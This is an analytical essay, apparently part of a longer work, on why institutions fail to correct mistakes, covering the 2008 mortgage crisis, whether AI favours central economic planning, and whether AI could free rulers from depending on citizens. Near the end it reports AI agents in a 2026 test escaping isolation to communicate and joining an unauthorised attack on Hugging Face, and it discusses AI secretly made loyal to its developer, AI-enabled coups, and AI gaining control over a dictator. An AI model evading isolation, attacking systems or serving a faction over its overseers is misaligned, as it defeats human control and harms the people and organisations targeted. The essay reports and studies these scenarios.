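Unlike Mao's China, the United States before 2008 had a free press, elections, thousands of competing lenders, three large rating agencies and several financial regulators. Most of these institutions still made the same mistake about mortgages.

Banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments. The safest claims lost money only if a large share of the borrowers defaulted, so they seemed almost free of risk if one assumed that defaults were independent. Suppose a bundle contains 100 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the safest claim loses money if more than 20 fail. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 1,200. Suppose instead that 5% of borrowers default in nine years out of ten, but in the remaining year house prices fall everywhere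 and 55% default. Each loan still has a 10% chance of default on average, but the safest claim now loses money about one time in ten.

Analysts could estimate the losses that falling house prices would cause, but they thought a nationwide fall very unlikely. In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008), Kristopher Gerardi and colleagues describe an August 2005 report by analysts at the bank Lehman Brothers. The analysts expected losses of about 17% on a group of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years. That was a reasonable forecast of the damage, but they called this case a "meltdown" and gave it a probability of only 5%. American house prices later fell by more than a quarter.

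The rating agencies made the same error on a large scale. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up, reported in 2011 that the agency Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the securities it had given that rating in 2006.

Self-interest and poor judgement both played a part. The banks that sold the securities also paid for the ratings, and lenders that sold their loans on lost little when borrowers defaulted. But many insiders seem to have believed in what they were selling. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong tested this by studying the home purchases and sales of 400 managers who worked in mortgage securities. If these managers had expected a crash, they should have sold their houses or avoided buying larger ones.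 On average they did neither, which suggests that firing a few cynics would not have prevented the crisis.

Some people did notice. In August 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told a meeting of central bankers that bankers' pay encouraged them to take hidden risks. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper misguided. Freedom of speech protected Rajan, who later ran India's central bank, but his warning did not persuade the audience, which had several years of high profits as evidence against it.

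Other critics backed their opinion with money. The investor John Paulson's funds made about $15 billion in 2007 by betting that mortgage securities would fail. In Hayek's account, such bets should help everybody, because they lower the price of a bad asset and so discourage people from producing more of it. They worked slowly here for several reasons:

- Until 2005, investors had no standard way to bet against these securities.
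- Someone who plans to make such a bet has reason to keep quiet until they have made it, because the bet becomes more expensive once others agree.
- A bet can be right but too early. Michael Burry, another investor who foresaw the crash, faced a revolt by clients who wanted their money back while prices were still high.
- Every bet needed someone on the other side. Banks packaged the opposite side of these bets into new securities and sold them to optimists, which increased the total losses when the market fell.

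Regulators had power that the investors lacked. Congress had given the Federal Reserve authority over unfair mortgage lending in 1994, but the Fed did not adopt strong general rules until July 2008. Several American states passed stricter laws, as Ostrom might have recommended, but in 2004 the federal regulator of national banks exempted those banks from many of them. Lenders could also choose between some regulators. These regulators depended on fees from the firms they supervised, so competition between them gave them a reason to be lenient. In 2007 Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, moved to a regulator with a milder reputation.

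Losses eventually led the market to end the worst lending, well before most governments acted. Subprime lenders began to fail in early 2007 as defaults rose and investors stopped buying their loans. But the collapse did enormous harm to people who had made no such loans. After Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system, and American unemployment reached 10% a year later. The rescue also weakened the lesson, because it spared many lenders and investors some of the losses from their mistakes.

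Regulators did learn some lessons from the financial crisis. In 2009 they tested how the 19 largest American banking companies would fare in a deeper recession and published the results for each one. Ten needed to raise a total of about $75 billion. Since then, banks have had to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, which can absorb losses. But the companies that issue securities still usually pay the agencies that rate those securities.

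### Where correction broke down

| Case | Step that failed | What forced the change |
|---|---|---|
| Great Leap famine | Leaders punished the reports and delayed the reversal | Mass starvation |
| Soviet genetics | Rulers refused to reverse the policy | The removal of Khrushchev |
| Chinese policy trials | The centre learnt too much from unusual places and unusual effort | No single event; the centre decides when to revise a policy |
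| 2008 crisis | Most experts failed to notice, and critics could not persuade them | Losses that lenders and banks could not absorb |

In the three disasters, somebody knew about the mistake well before it ended. More critics would not have helped Soviet biology much, because the existing ones had already published the right answer. Those critics needed someone with the power to overrule or remove Lysenko's patrons. American bankers faced no such patron and could have changed course at any time, but they lacked good enough evidence about house prices, and perhaps colleagues who had not learnt their trade in the same long boom.

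The time between the warning and the change also varied greatly, and the freer country was not always quicker. China's government began to reverse the Great Leap about a year after Peng's letter, while American lenders carried on for well over a year after Rajan's speech. But millions of people starved during the Chinese delay. A slow correction is tolerable if the delay only costs money that a country can later earn back. When people are dying, critics need to reach someone who can act within weeks, and China's leaders had just shown their colleagues that a minister could be punished for trying.

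## Whether AI makes central economic decisions better than local ones

During the Great Leap famine, China's planners needed more than a year to verify a harvest. With satellite images, phones and AI, a ministry might now get a good estimate within days and recalculate every county's deliveries the same day. Hayek's case against central planning relied on such delays and on his doubt that people could put most of what they know into a report. If AI can overcome both problems, one of the main reasons for leaving economic decisions to many people weakens.

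Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI able to do all the mental work people do would overcome the obstacles to central decision-making and make economic decisions much more centralised. They base this on a model of who should own what within a business.

### A head office and two cafés

In the model, a head office works with two local managers, who might each run a café in the same chain. Contracts between them cannot cover everything. A manager can learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and the head office can improve its products, but neither can write an enforceable promise to do this well. Their effort therefore depends on what they expect to gain from it, which in turn depends on who owns the cafés. Events happen in this order:

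1. The three parties agree on who will own each café.
2. Each of them puts in effort, which raises the chain's income.
3. They bargain over the income. Each party's share depends on how much it adds to the groups it could join, including what it could earn alone.

Economists call this way of sharing income the Shapley value. Each party receives the average of what it would add if the three arrived in random order. A manager has a 1/2 chance of arriving before the head office and having to work alone, because the managers cannot do business together without it. The manager has a 1/6 chance of finding only the head office there and a 1/3 chance of arriving last.

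The result depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ (lambda), is how many times more a person's effort yields when the head office directs both cafés together instead of just one. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the share of their effort's value that a manager could still produce without the head office.

Suppose a bit more effort by a manager adds 1 to income when the manager and the head office run a single café together. If the head office owns both cafés, the same effort adds λ when they work together, but nothing when the manager is alone without a café. If the manager owns the café, the effort adds 1 when they work together and α when the manager is alone. The full group has both cafés under either arrangement, so that case does not affect the comparison. Central ownership therefore gives managers more reason to work hard if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. If α is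 0.2, λ must be above 1.6. The head office always has more reason to work hard when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold central ownership gives everyone more reason to work hard, and the chain earns more in total.

But if managers cannot pass on what they know, local ownership is better, as Hayek would have expected. A café is then useless without its own manager's knowledge, so the head office gains nothing from owning a second café when it is dealing with only one manager. The coordination gain therefore drops out of the comparison, while a manager who owns a café can still fall back on it.

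Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI can make this knowledge transferable by digitising old records, learning unwritten skills from watching experts, and finding patterns in sales data that no shopkeeper would notice. Once the knowledge is transferable, the threshold of 1 + 3α applies again.

Central ownership is better whenever λ is above the threshold. A λ below the threshold doesn't show that the managers should own their cafés, because central ownership can still be better, for example if the head office's effort matters much more than theirs.

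### How much a head office can handle

A head office could receive every café's data and still lack the time to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N cafés, of which the head office can process only K. The other cafés get no coordination gain, and their managers have lost the security of owning them. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

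The table gives this threshold for a chain of ten cafés.

| Cafés the head office can process | Coordination gain needed if α = 0.2 | Coordination gain needed if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

If α is 0.2, a head office that can keep up with only two of the ten cafés must make effort more than six times as productive to guarantee that central ownership is justified. A head office that can keep up with all ten must make effort only about 25% more productive. AI raises K because it can read far more than a human manager, and faster.

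The formula assumes that the coordination gain is the same no matter which cafés the head office combines or how many. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Ten cafés that share a bakery may gain a lot from joint planning, while ten in different countries may gain little.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect some decisions to stay local. AI trained on past data may fail in rare situations, and people may insist on a human judge or pilot. Distance can also rule out central control, as with a Mars rover, which has to steer itself because radio signals take several minutes to reach it. Local decisions may also work better in turbulent periods, when people must react quickly to new conditions. But they expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

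### What local people lose when their knowledge moves

Local knowledge makes people useful and gives them bargaining power. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) illustrates this with a wholesaler who sells through a local shopkeeper. At first, each has knowledge the other needs, so they split the income equally. Each therefore gets only half the benefit of their own effort, and neither works as hard as would be best for both. Then the wholesaler acquires technology that predicts local demand at least as well as the shopkeeper does, and hires the shopkeeper.

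We can scale the figures in their example to pounds. Before the change, the business takes in £80,000 and each side receives £40,000. The effort costs each of them the equivalent of £10,000, so each is £30,000 better off than if they had not traded. Afterwards, both work twice as hard and the business takes in £160,000. The shopkeeper still receives £40,000, which now only just covers the cost of the effort. The total gain rises from £60,000 to £80,000, and the wholesaler gets all £80,000.

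Central control is therefore more efficient in this example, but the shopkeeper still has good reason to oppose it. It also removes a check on the wholesaler. Once the shopkeeper's knowledge is no longer essential, he is easy to replace and can't refuse to stock a product that customers will dislike.

### Evidence from cookies and superstores

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that this kind of centralisation is already under way. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system at headquarters that sent each shop instructions on when to mix dough, bake, and hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said that a shop manager's responsibility was to carry out the plan, "not to plan". In 1987 Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite. By 1991 a system generated each store's orders automatically, and central managers decided what every store would sell.

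Large retailers have also taken over much of the American market. The four biggest firms' share of retail sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Firms with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the four largest firms in each industry have gained 5 to 8 percentage points of market share since the late 1990s. Firms that spend more on information technology have tended to grow larger.

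Little of this evidence concerns AI. The Mrs. Fields program was an expert system, an early kind of AI that follows rules written by people, but Walmart relied mostly on satellites and databases. Most of the retail figures predate ChatGPT. In the only example with a modern language model, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop. The shop made no profit, and some of Claude's decisions were absurd. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

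Market concentration is also different from central decision-making, because a giant retailer can let its store managers choose their stock and the owner of three shops can dictate every detail. Much of the rise in retail concentration since 1990 came from chains expanding into new areas. If the same four chains open in every town, their national share rises even if each town has as many shops as before. But fewer head offices then decide what people across the country can buy, so a mistake by one of them affects more towns.

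*Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, a Census Bureau working paper, has more direct evidence on managers' freedom. It covers more than 25,000 American factories and compares 2010 with 2015, by which time many more of them used software to make predictions from data. Headquarters tended to decide which data the factories collected, and the factories where it did delegated fewer decisions. This fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction. But companies that already preferred central control may have been keener to collect data, so the software may not have caused the difference.

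### Goldfarb's reply

Knowledge can also move away from the centre. The economist Avi Goldfarb, in a published discussion of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper (*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*), points out that a franchise's head office has much tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already spells out many of the decisions made in each café. AI might therefore make the head office easier to replace than the café manager. A restaurant owner could use it to forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain.

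Goldfarb adds that AI can give one person abilities that used to require a department. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well in an innovation challenge as teams without it. Small businesses can also coordinate without a common owner. Online platforms such as Shopify provide payments and logistics to millions of sellers, who still decide what to sell.

In the model's terms, Goldfarb argues that AI raises α as well as λ and K. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold for two cafés rises from 1.6 to 3.4, and the last column of the table shows how the thresholds for ten cafés rise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that knowledge can flow outwards, but expect coordination to matter more wherever businesses depend heavily on one another. The two sides therefore disagree about which of these quantities AI will raise most, and neither has measured them.

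Goldfarb's argument also requires AI to spread widely. He notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and that 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. He says Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason to expect more powerful AI to spread less widely. If a few companies controlled access to it, a restaurant owner who no longer needed the franchise might depend on an AI supplier instead.

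Both papers mention a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that one person will be able to run a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat this as centralisation, because one person would control what thousands of employees once did. Goldfarb says it could equally be radical decentralisation. Which it is depends on whether anyone can start such a company without permission and on how many there are, since ten thousand competing companies would spread power much more widely than ten.

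### Why better AI could shrink firms and then enlarge them

Other models suggest the effect on firms could change direction as AI improves. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) divides a firm into workers, who attempt problems, and more knowledgeable "solvers", who help when workers get stuck. Suppose a solver takes half as long to answer a question as a worker spends on a project. One solver can then support four workers if they can handle half of their problems alone, or ten if they can handle 80%.

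Basic AI, with the knowledge of an ordinary worker, takes over routine work and pushes people into solving harder problems. More advanced AI, with the knowledge of the people who solve those problems, takes over the harder problems and pushes people into routine work. According to an earlier abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2024), basic AI makes firms smaller. Advanced AI makes them larger and more productive, according to *How AI Could Reshape Work and the Economy*, a summary of the research.

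These results assume that AI can work on its own. Ide and Talamàs also find that AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable people most, which fits Goldfarb's hopes for small businesses, but total output is lower than with AI that can also work on its own. If governments restrict AI to giving advice, they may keep more decisions with people on the spot but reduce total output.

In this model, no firm uses the same AI as both worker and solver, because the solver would get stuck on the same problems as the worker. Similarly, a second evaluator in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy adds nothing if it always agrees with the first. A head office that uses the same AI model to run its shops and to check on them may therefore have less supervision than its organisation chart shows.

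In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) separate an AI's competence at tasks from its ability to coordinate with others. In their main example, output per worker is highest when a firm has 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 members, where c measures how well members build on one another's work. This best size is six if c is 0.75, 34 if c is 0.95, and 174 if c is 0.99. Once c is above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker. Greater competence raises output without changing the best size.

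AI that is competent but poor at coordinating could therefore leave firms small, or even shrink them as managers need fewer people. If its coordination then passed the threshold, a single giant firm could quickly take over a large market, while firms run by people might survive in small ones. Imas and colleagues present these as scenarios, not forecasts, and say that current AI systems still coordinate badly.

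How fast an industry's knowledge changes may also matter. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that AI helps large firms grow where knowledge is stable, because managers can supervise more people without losing control. But in fast-changing fields such as law, medicine and software, firms have to keep rewriting their internal systems, which becomes disproportionately expensive as they grow. Hayek's argument would then still hold in the industries that change fastest, including some of those that use AI most.

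### Evidence on firms up to 2026

Large firms have taken up AI faster than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a Census Bureau survey, found that 18% of American firms, accounting for 32% of employment, were using AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50–60% used AI. Most firms that used AI did so in only a few parts of the business.

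The gap between small and large firms persisted through the summer. Census figures up to August 2026, plotted in Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*, show that roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI. Goldfarb's figures on how quickly individuals took up chatbots are therefore too optimistic a guide to small businesses' use of AI. Still, a small firm can usually buy access to AI, whereas it could not buy access to Walmart's satellite network.

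Evidence on new businesses favours Goldfarb. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) ranked American industries by how much of their work people were already giving to the AI model Claude. After generative AI became widely available, the number of new firms grew over 20% more in the industries above the median than in those below it. The new firms were about 25% smaller, but total employment in new firms still rose by 7% because there were so many more of them. More of them also started in places with little venture capital, as we would expect if founders now need less money and fewer specialists.

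*AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) estimates that areas of China already active in AI gained about 410,000 extra firms in the two years after ChatGPT's release, or 6% of all new firms in the country. The increase came entirely from small firms, and the number of new large firms in those areas fell.

A third study, *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026), gives this pattern weaker support. It compares applications to start a business in October 2022 and March 2026. Applications rose by 46% in professional services, which AI can affect a great deal, and by 7% in construction, which it affects much less. But they rose by only 7% in finance too, the sector most exposed to AI. Across 19 sectors, applications grew faster where exposure to AI was greater. When Gallacher divided the economy into 83 sectors, the link appeared only when larger sectors had more weight, and he could not rule out other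 causes.

Applications from businesses that planned to pay wages fell overall during the same period, so many of the new founders may be working alone. A country with many one-person firms has more people trying their own ideas, but most of those firms may stay too small to take customers from a large company that makes a mistake.

Many of the new firms also depend heavily on their suppliers. Bena and colleagues found that only 5.2% of the startups they studied, all with products built on generative AI, had low dependence on other companies' AI. Founders can choose their own products and customers, but a supplier that raises prices or withdraws a model could affect thousands of them at once.

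New firms might also eventually catch up with old ones by using AI's written records of how those firms work. IESE Business School describes research by Martin Beraja and Eduard Talamàs in which former employees, consultants and suppliers can carry this knowledge to new firms, which would otherwise need years to learn it. Beraja and Talamàs calculate that American output could be about twice as high with such technology as without it. Their estimate comes from a model combined with data on firms' size and age, so the gain is hypothetical.

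There is much less evidence on whether AI has changed established industries. Imas and colleagues see no big effect on market structure so far, though they mention leaner startups, flatter management and steady or rising demand for experienced managers. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) predicts on theoretical grounds that most employees will lose autonomy as companies collect more data, while those who manage the AI will keep theirs. So far, generative AI seems to have increased the number of people starting businesses without clearly reducing the power of large ones. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument is about much more capable AI, so this does not refute it.

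### Computing an answer and noticing a wrong one

Nobody in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model makes a bad decision. More effort always increases income, the head office makes good use of every café it can process, and the three parties agree on whichever form of ownership earns the most in total. The model therefore excludes both errors of judgement, such as misreading what customers want, and errors of interest, such as a head office taking over cafés to profit at the managers' expense. Although it can show that a well-informed centre would coordinate better, it doesn't test whether the centre would notice when its plan was wrong.

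Suppose ten cafés must decide whether to open at six in the morning, and the same answer is right for all of them. A head office using AI is right 90% of the time, and a manager deciding alone is right 80% of the time. In the first year, an average of nine cafés make the right choice under central control, compared with eight under local control.

When the head office is wrong, however, all ten cafés are wrong, and nobody can see what the alternative would have earned. Ten managers who judge independently will almost never all be wrong. If the unsuccessful ones copy the successful ones after a year, all ten cafés will almost always be right from then on. Over three years, local control averages 28 successful café-years and central control averages 27, even though the head office has better judgement than any manager.

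The best reply is that a head office can run its own experiment by telling nine cafés to follow its judgement and one to do the opposite. An average of 8.2 cafés would then be right in the first year and all ten afterwards, slightly better than under local control. AI would make such trials easier to plan and interpret. But the head office must first suspect that it might be wrong and then accept a probable loss at one café to find out, since managers who no longer control their cafés can't run the trial for it.

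If a café chain never experiments, a competitor can open at six and take its customers, but a planner who owned every café in the country would have no competitors. The planner would also find it harder to tell what a café is worth, because nobody would be buying or selling them. The economist Ludwig von Mises made a similar argument in 1920, saying that genuine prices for capital goods such as factories cannot exist without private ownership. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this argument, but they direct their model at Hayek's. A faster computer does not solve the problem Mises described, because that problem is the lack of a market. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of decisions within a firm can support sweeping conclusions about socialism.

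Good coordination can even spread a mistake. Imas and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. They exchanged 70,000 messages based on false beliefs about how the test was graded. Acting on these beliefs, 700 of them then joined an unauthorised attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

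The economist Daron Acemoglu raised a different objection in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate. Some writers hope for what he calls "AI socialism", in which AI tells a benevolent planner how to allocate everything. Acemoglu answers that Stalin caused the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s by taking as much grain as possible, not by miscalculating. Stalin already had enough information to do this, and better AI would have helped him find more grain.

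Acemoglu also points out that Hayek was concerned with how people adapt to change, and so with how they create new information as well as use what already exists. An AI trained on every past sale has no sales data for a product that nobody has yet tried to sell. It might predict those sales well, but someone still has to offer the product for sale to find out whether the prediction was right.

If most people get their information from the same AI model, a market with many buyers and sellers may no longer bring together many independent judgements. Acemoglu therefore thinks that defenders of decentralisation should now welcome regulation, which many of Hayek's followers opposed. But regulators make central decisions too, and one who misjudged which AI products to restrict could stop thousands of firms from trying something better.

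## Whether AI frees rulers from depending on other people

To take Ukraine's grain, Stalin needed officials to set quotas, activists to search barns, and police to stop hungry farmers from leaving. Popper thought every tyrant would need such helpers until one person could gather enough physical power to dominate everyone else. AI that could do the helpers' work might give one person that much power.

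### The people a ruler needs

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* how governments depend on the people they govern. Most governments rely on taxes, so they gain when citizens are educated and productive. They need officials to apply the law, and those officials use their own judgement. They also need soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. This dependence may do more than elections to keep governments roughly in line with what people want.

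In August 1991, for example, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Alpha, an elite KGB unit, refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

If an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Replacing 18 of the commanders with AI systems that always obey raises that chance to 0.8², or 64%. The same formula describes Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, where one refusal stops a project.

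Real commanders watch one another. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mainly want to end up on the winning side. They therefore tend to refuse together or not at all. This makes them a less reliable check than the calculation suggests, and most of Stalin's grain collectors did obey.

AI systems could behave even more alike. If a thousand drones run the same model, they will probably all obey an illegal order or all refuse it. The model could be a better safeguard than a thousand soldiers if it reliably refused such orders, but it would be no safeguard if it obeyed one person.

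New weapons have changed whom rulers need in the past. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) gives the example of Japan's samurai, highly skilled swordsmen who lost their place in society once peasant conscripts with modern rifles could defeat them. Rifles made rulers depend on large numbers of ordinary people, and AI-controlled weapons could reduce that dependence.

Writers who worry about this describe three dangers. A small group could seize power deliberately, people could lose influence gradually without anyone planning it, or rulers already in office could neglect citizens whose taxes they no longer need.

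### Deliberate seizure by a small group

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a few people take over even an established democracy. An army might build AI systems loyal to a head of state instead of the law. A developer might secretly make its systems loyal to itself and sell them to governments. The danger is greatest if only a few people can use the most capable AI, because nobody else could detect or resist what they were doing.

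Hadshar also points out, in *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, that large undertakings have always needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Leaders have to convince their workers that the work is good, or at least acceptable, but a leader with an AI workforce could skip that step.

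The profile's overall argument has three stages. First, automation reduces the value of most people's labour and lets small groups do much more. Some of those groups then gain political power by seizing it, becoming enormously rich, or making it hard for others to understand what is happening. Finally, they use their advantage to stay in power. A successful coup would complete only part of this process, since no government today makes all the world's important decisions.

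80,000 Hours considers extreme concentration of power likely enough to be very worrying but far from certain. AI may turn out to be less powerful than many people expect. If AI speeds up AI research only modestly, no developer will get far ahead of its rivals. Most people who are powerful today would lose from a takeover and would try to prevent it. Plotters would also have to trust their own AI, and they might not want to give it an army if they suspected that it had goals of its own.

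### Gradual loss of influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that can arise without anyone intending harm. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better, and companies that refuse lose customers to those that switch. Workers have received about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If wages shrink, ordinary people have less influence over what the economy produces, and governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies.

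Governments meanwhile hand over their own work to AI. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Each step looks sensible because crime may fall and public services may improve. Elections continue, but the winners control less and less of what the government does. People might still be much richer than they are today. In a worse scenario, they can no longer afford land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

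In this account, rulers may also lose control, because AI systems make decisions too quickly and in too much detail for any person to follow. Preventing coups would therefore not solve the problem.

AI officials appeal to rulers partly because, if the controls on them work, they do not take bribes, build up independent power or object on grounds of conscience. But independent officials have sometimes protected people who were right, as Igor Kurchatov did with Soviet geneticists, and a perfectly obedient civil service would not have done this.

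In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that this story leaves out conflict, because it includes feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it down. People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to take their jobs may strike or vote for restrictions long before it does. Jedlička suggests that some of the most serious disruption could come from such reactions, as well as from the technology itself.

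Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make resistance harder to organise. People would also have the strongest reason to resist only after employers and governments had stopped needing them, when resistance would be less effective. Jedlička's criticism is a reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but the people who resist could still lose.

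### Governments that live on AI revenue

A government could also keep full control but lose interest in its citizens. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare this with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. Building schools raises revenue for a government funded by income tax, but not for one funded by oil. AI could likewise bring in revenue without an educated population, and unlike an oil field, it would not run out.

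In 2022, taxes on companies supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's government revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest that rich countries should start to worry when AI and other large companies supply shares like oil's in those two countries.

Some oil states have treated their people much better than others. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor around 1970, had a single ruler for decades afterwards, and later earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, early deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

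Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan had reason to fear an uprising and spent money on public services to prevent one. If they are right, oil revenue alone does not make rulers neglect their people. But advanced AI could remove this reason to spend on public services, because surveillance and autonomous weapons could protect rulers from revolt.

Norway escaped the curse differently, because it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly strong democracies avoided this. Voters who can still dismiss a government can make it share its revenue from AI, even if it doesn't need their taxes.

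One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what good institutions achieve. The reader also found it implausible that AI would become able to do every job and then stop improving while still harmless and under its owners' control. Both objections seem fair. The comparison with oil helps explain the incentives rulers would have, but it is a poor basis for predicting how they will act.

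Rulers might also trade dependence on people within the state for dependence on AI companies. Carvalho imagines these companies cutting off a country's access to essential systems, which would be equivalent to a national strike. A president who no longer needed tax officials would then have to stay on good terms with a supplier, possibly a foreign one. Carvalho presents his scenario, in which elites also undo reforms such as public education, as unlikely but extreme.

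### Surveillance and unrest in China

Most of this is speculation about future AI, but China's police have used facial recognition for years. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether local governments buy it to control unrest and whether it works. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats from a database of news reports covering 2014 to 2020. They also searched about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies had bought from facial-recognition companies. In one, a city police department ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

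Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest. When a prefecture (a district below a province) had 18 more incidents of unrest (one standard deviation), its security agencies signed about 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter (0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it.

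It is harder to find out whether the technology reduces unrest, because the police buy most of it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make it look as though cameras cause protests. Beraja and colleagues got round this problem by using the weather:

1. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm or poor visibility changes the chance that people in a given prefecture will protest too.
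2. The police cannot influence the weather, so unrest that follows from it has nothing to do with how much technology they own.
3. If facial recognition works, weather that favours unrest should produce less of it in places where the police already have more of the technology.

They found this pattern for technology the police had bought, but not for similar technology in places such as banks, hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the prefectures were calmer just because they were richer or more modern.

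The police also came to need fewer people. Agencies that had bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff, and more of the new posts were skilled desk jobs. Two years after its first security contract in a troubled area, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Many of these products were for ordinary customers, so political control helped pay for commercial innovation.

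Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their results concern one technology in one country, and fewer protests in a prefecture do not mean its residents are less angry. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million people, but the government still lost power when the crowds grew and its forces did not shoot.

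The political scientist Xu Xu (2021) found that Chinese counties with new digital surveillance systems spent more on security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can identify its most determined opponents has less need to keep everyone else content. This finding supports the concern about neglectful rulers more directly than the comparison with oil does.

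Suppressing protest can also hide mistakes from the government. Some scholars argue that news of local unrest helps Beijing discover what local officials are hiding. If facial recognition stops farmers from protesting a bad policy, the central government may not hear about it until it has done much more damage.

### What AI would tell an autocrat

Autocrats who restrict elections and open debate have trouble finding out what people think. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that machine learning appeals to these autocrats because it seems to show whether people like a policy without the risk of asking them in public, but that it is likely to strengthen the autocrats' illusions.

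Suppose an AI system estimates support for a fertiliser ban from what farmers write online. If the police punish farmers who complain, fewer will complain, and the system will report that support is growing. The ruler may then extend the ban and punish those who object to the extension, which makes the next report show even more support.

Democracies use biased data too, but outsiders can point out the bias. Farrell and colleagues think that autocracies are at least as prone to bias and that their leaders are especially unlikely to see it. There is some evidence that censorship affects what AI learns. In 2021 the political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts compared language software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with software trained on Chinese Wikipedia. The Baidu version associated words such as "democracy" more closely with negative adjectives. The software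 was far simpler than a modern AI model, and its bias concerned political language, not harvests.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that societies stay healthy through "self-correcting mechanisms", institutions such as courts, newspapers and scientific journals that look for errors, including their own. Dictatorships have few of them, and adding AI does not create any. Harari also warns that a dictator who relies on AI could come under its control. To gain power in a dictatorship, an AI system would have to influence only one distrustful ruler, whereas in a democracy it would have to get past many people and institutions.

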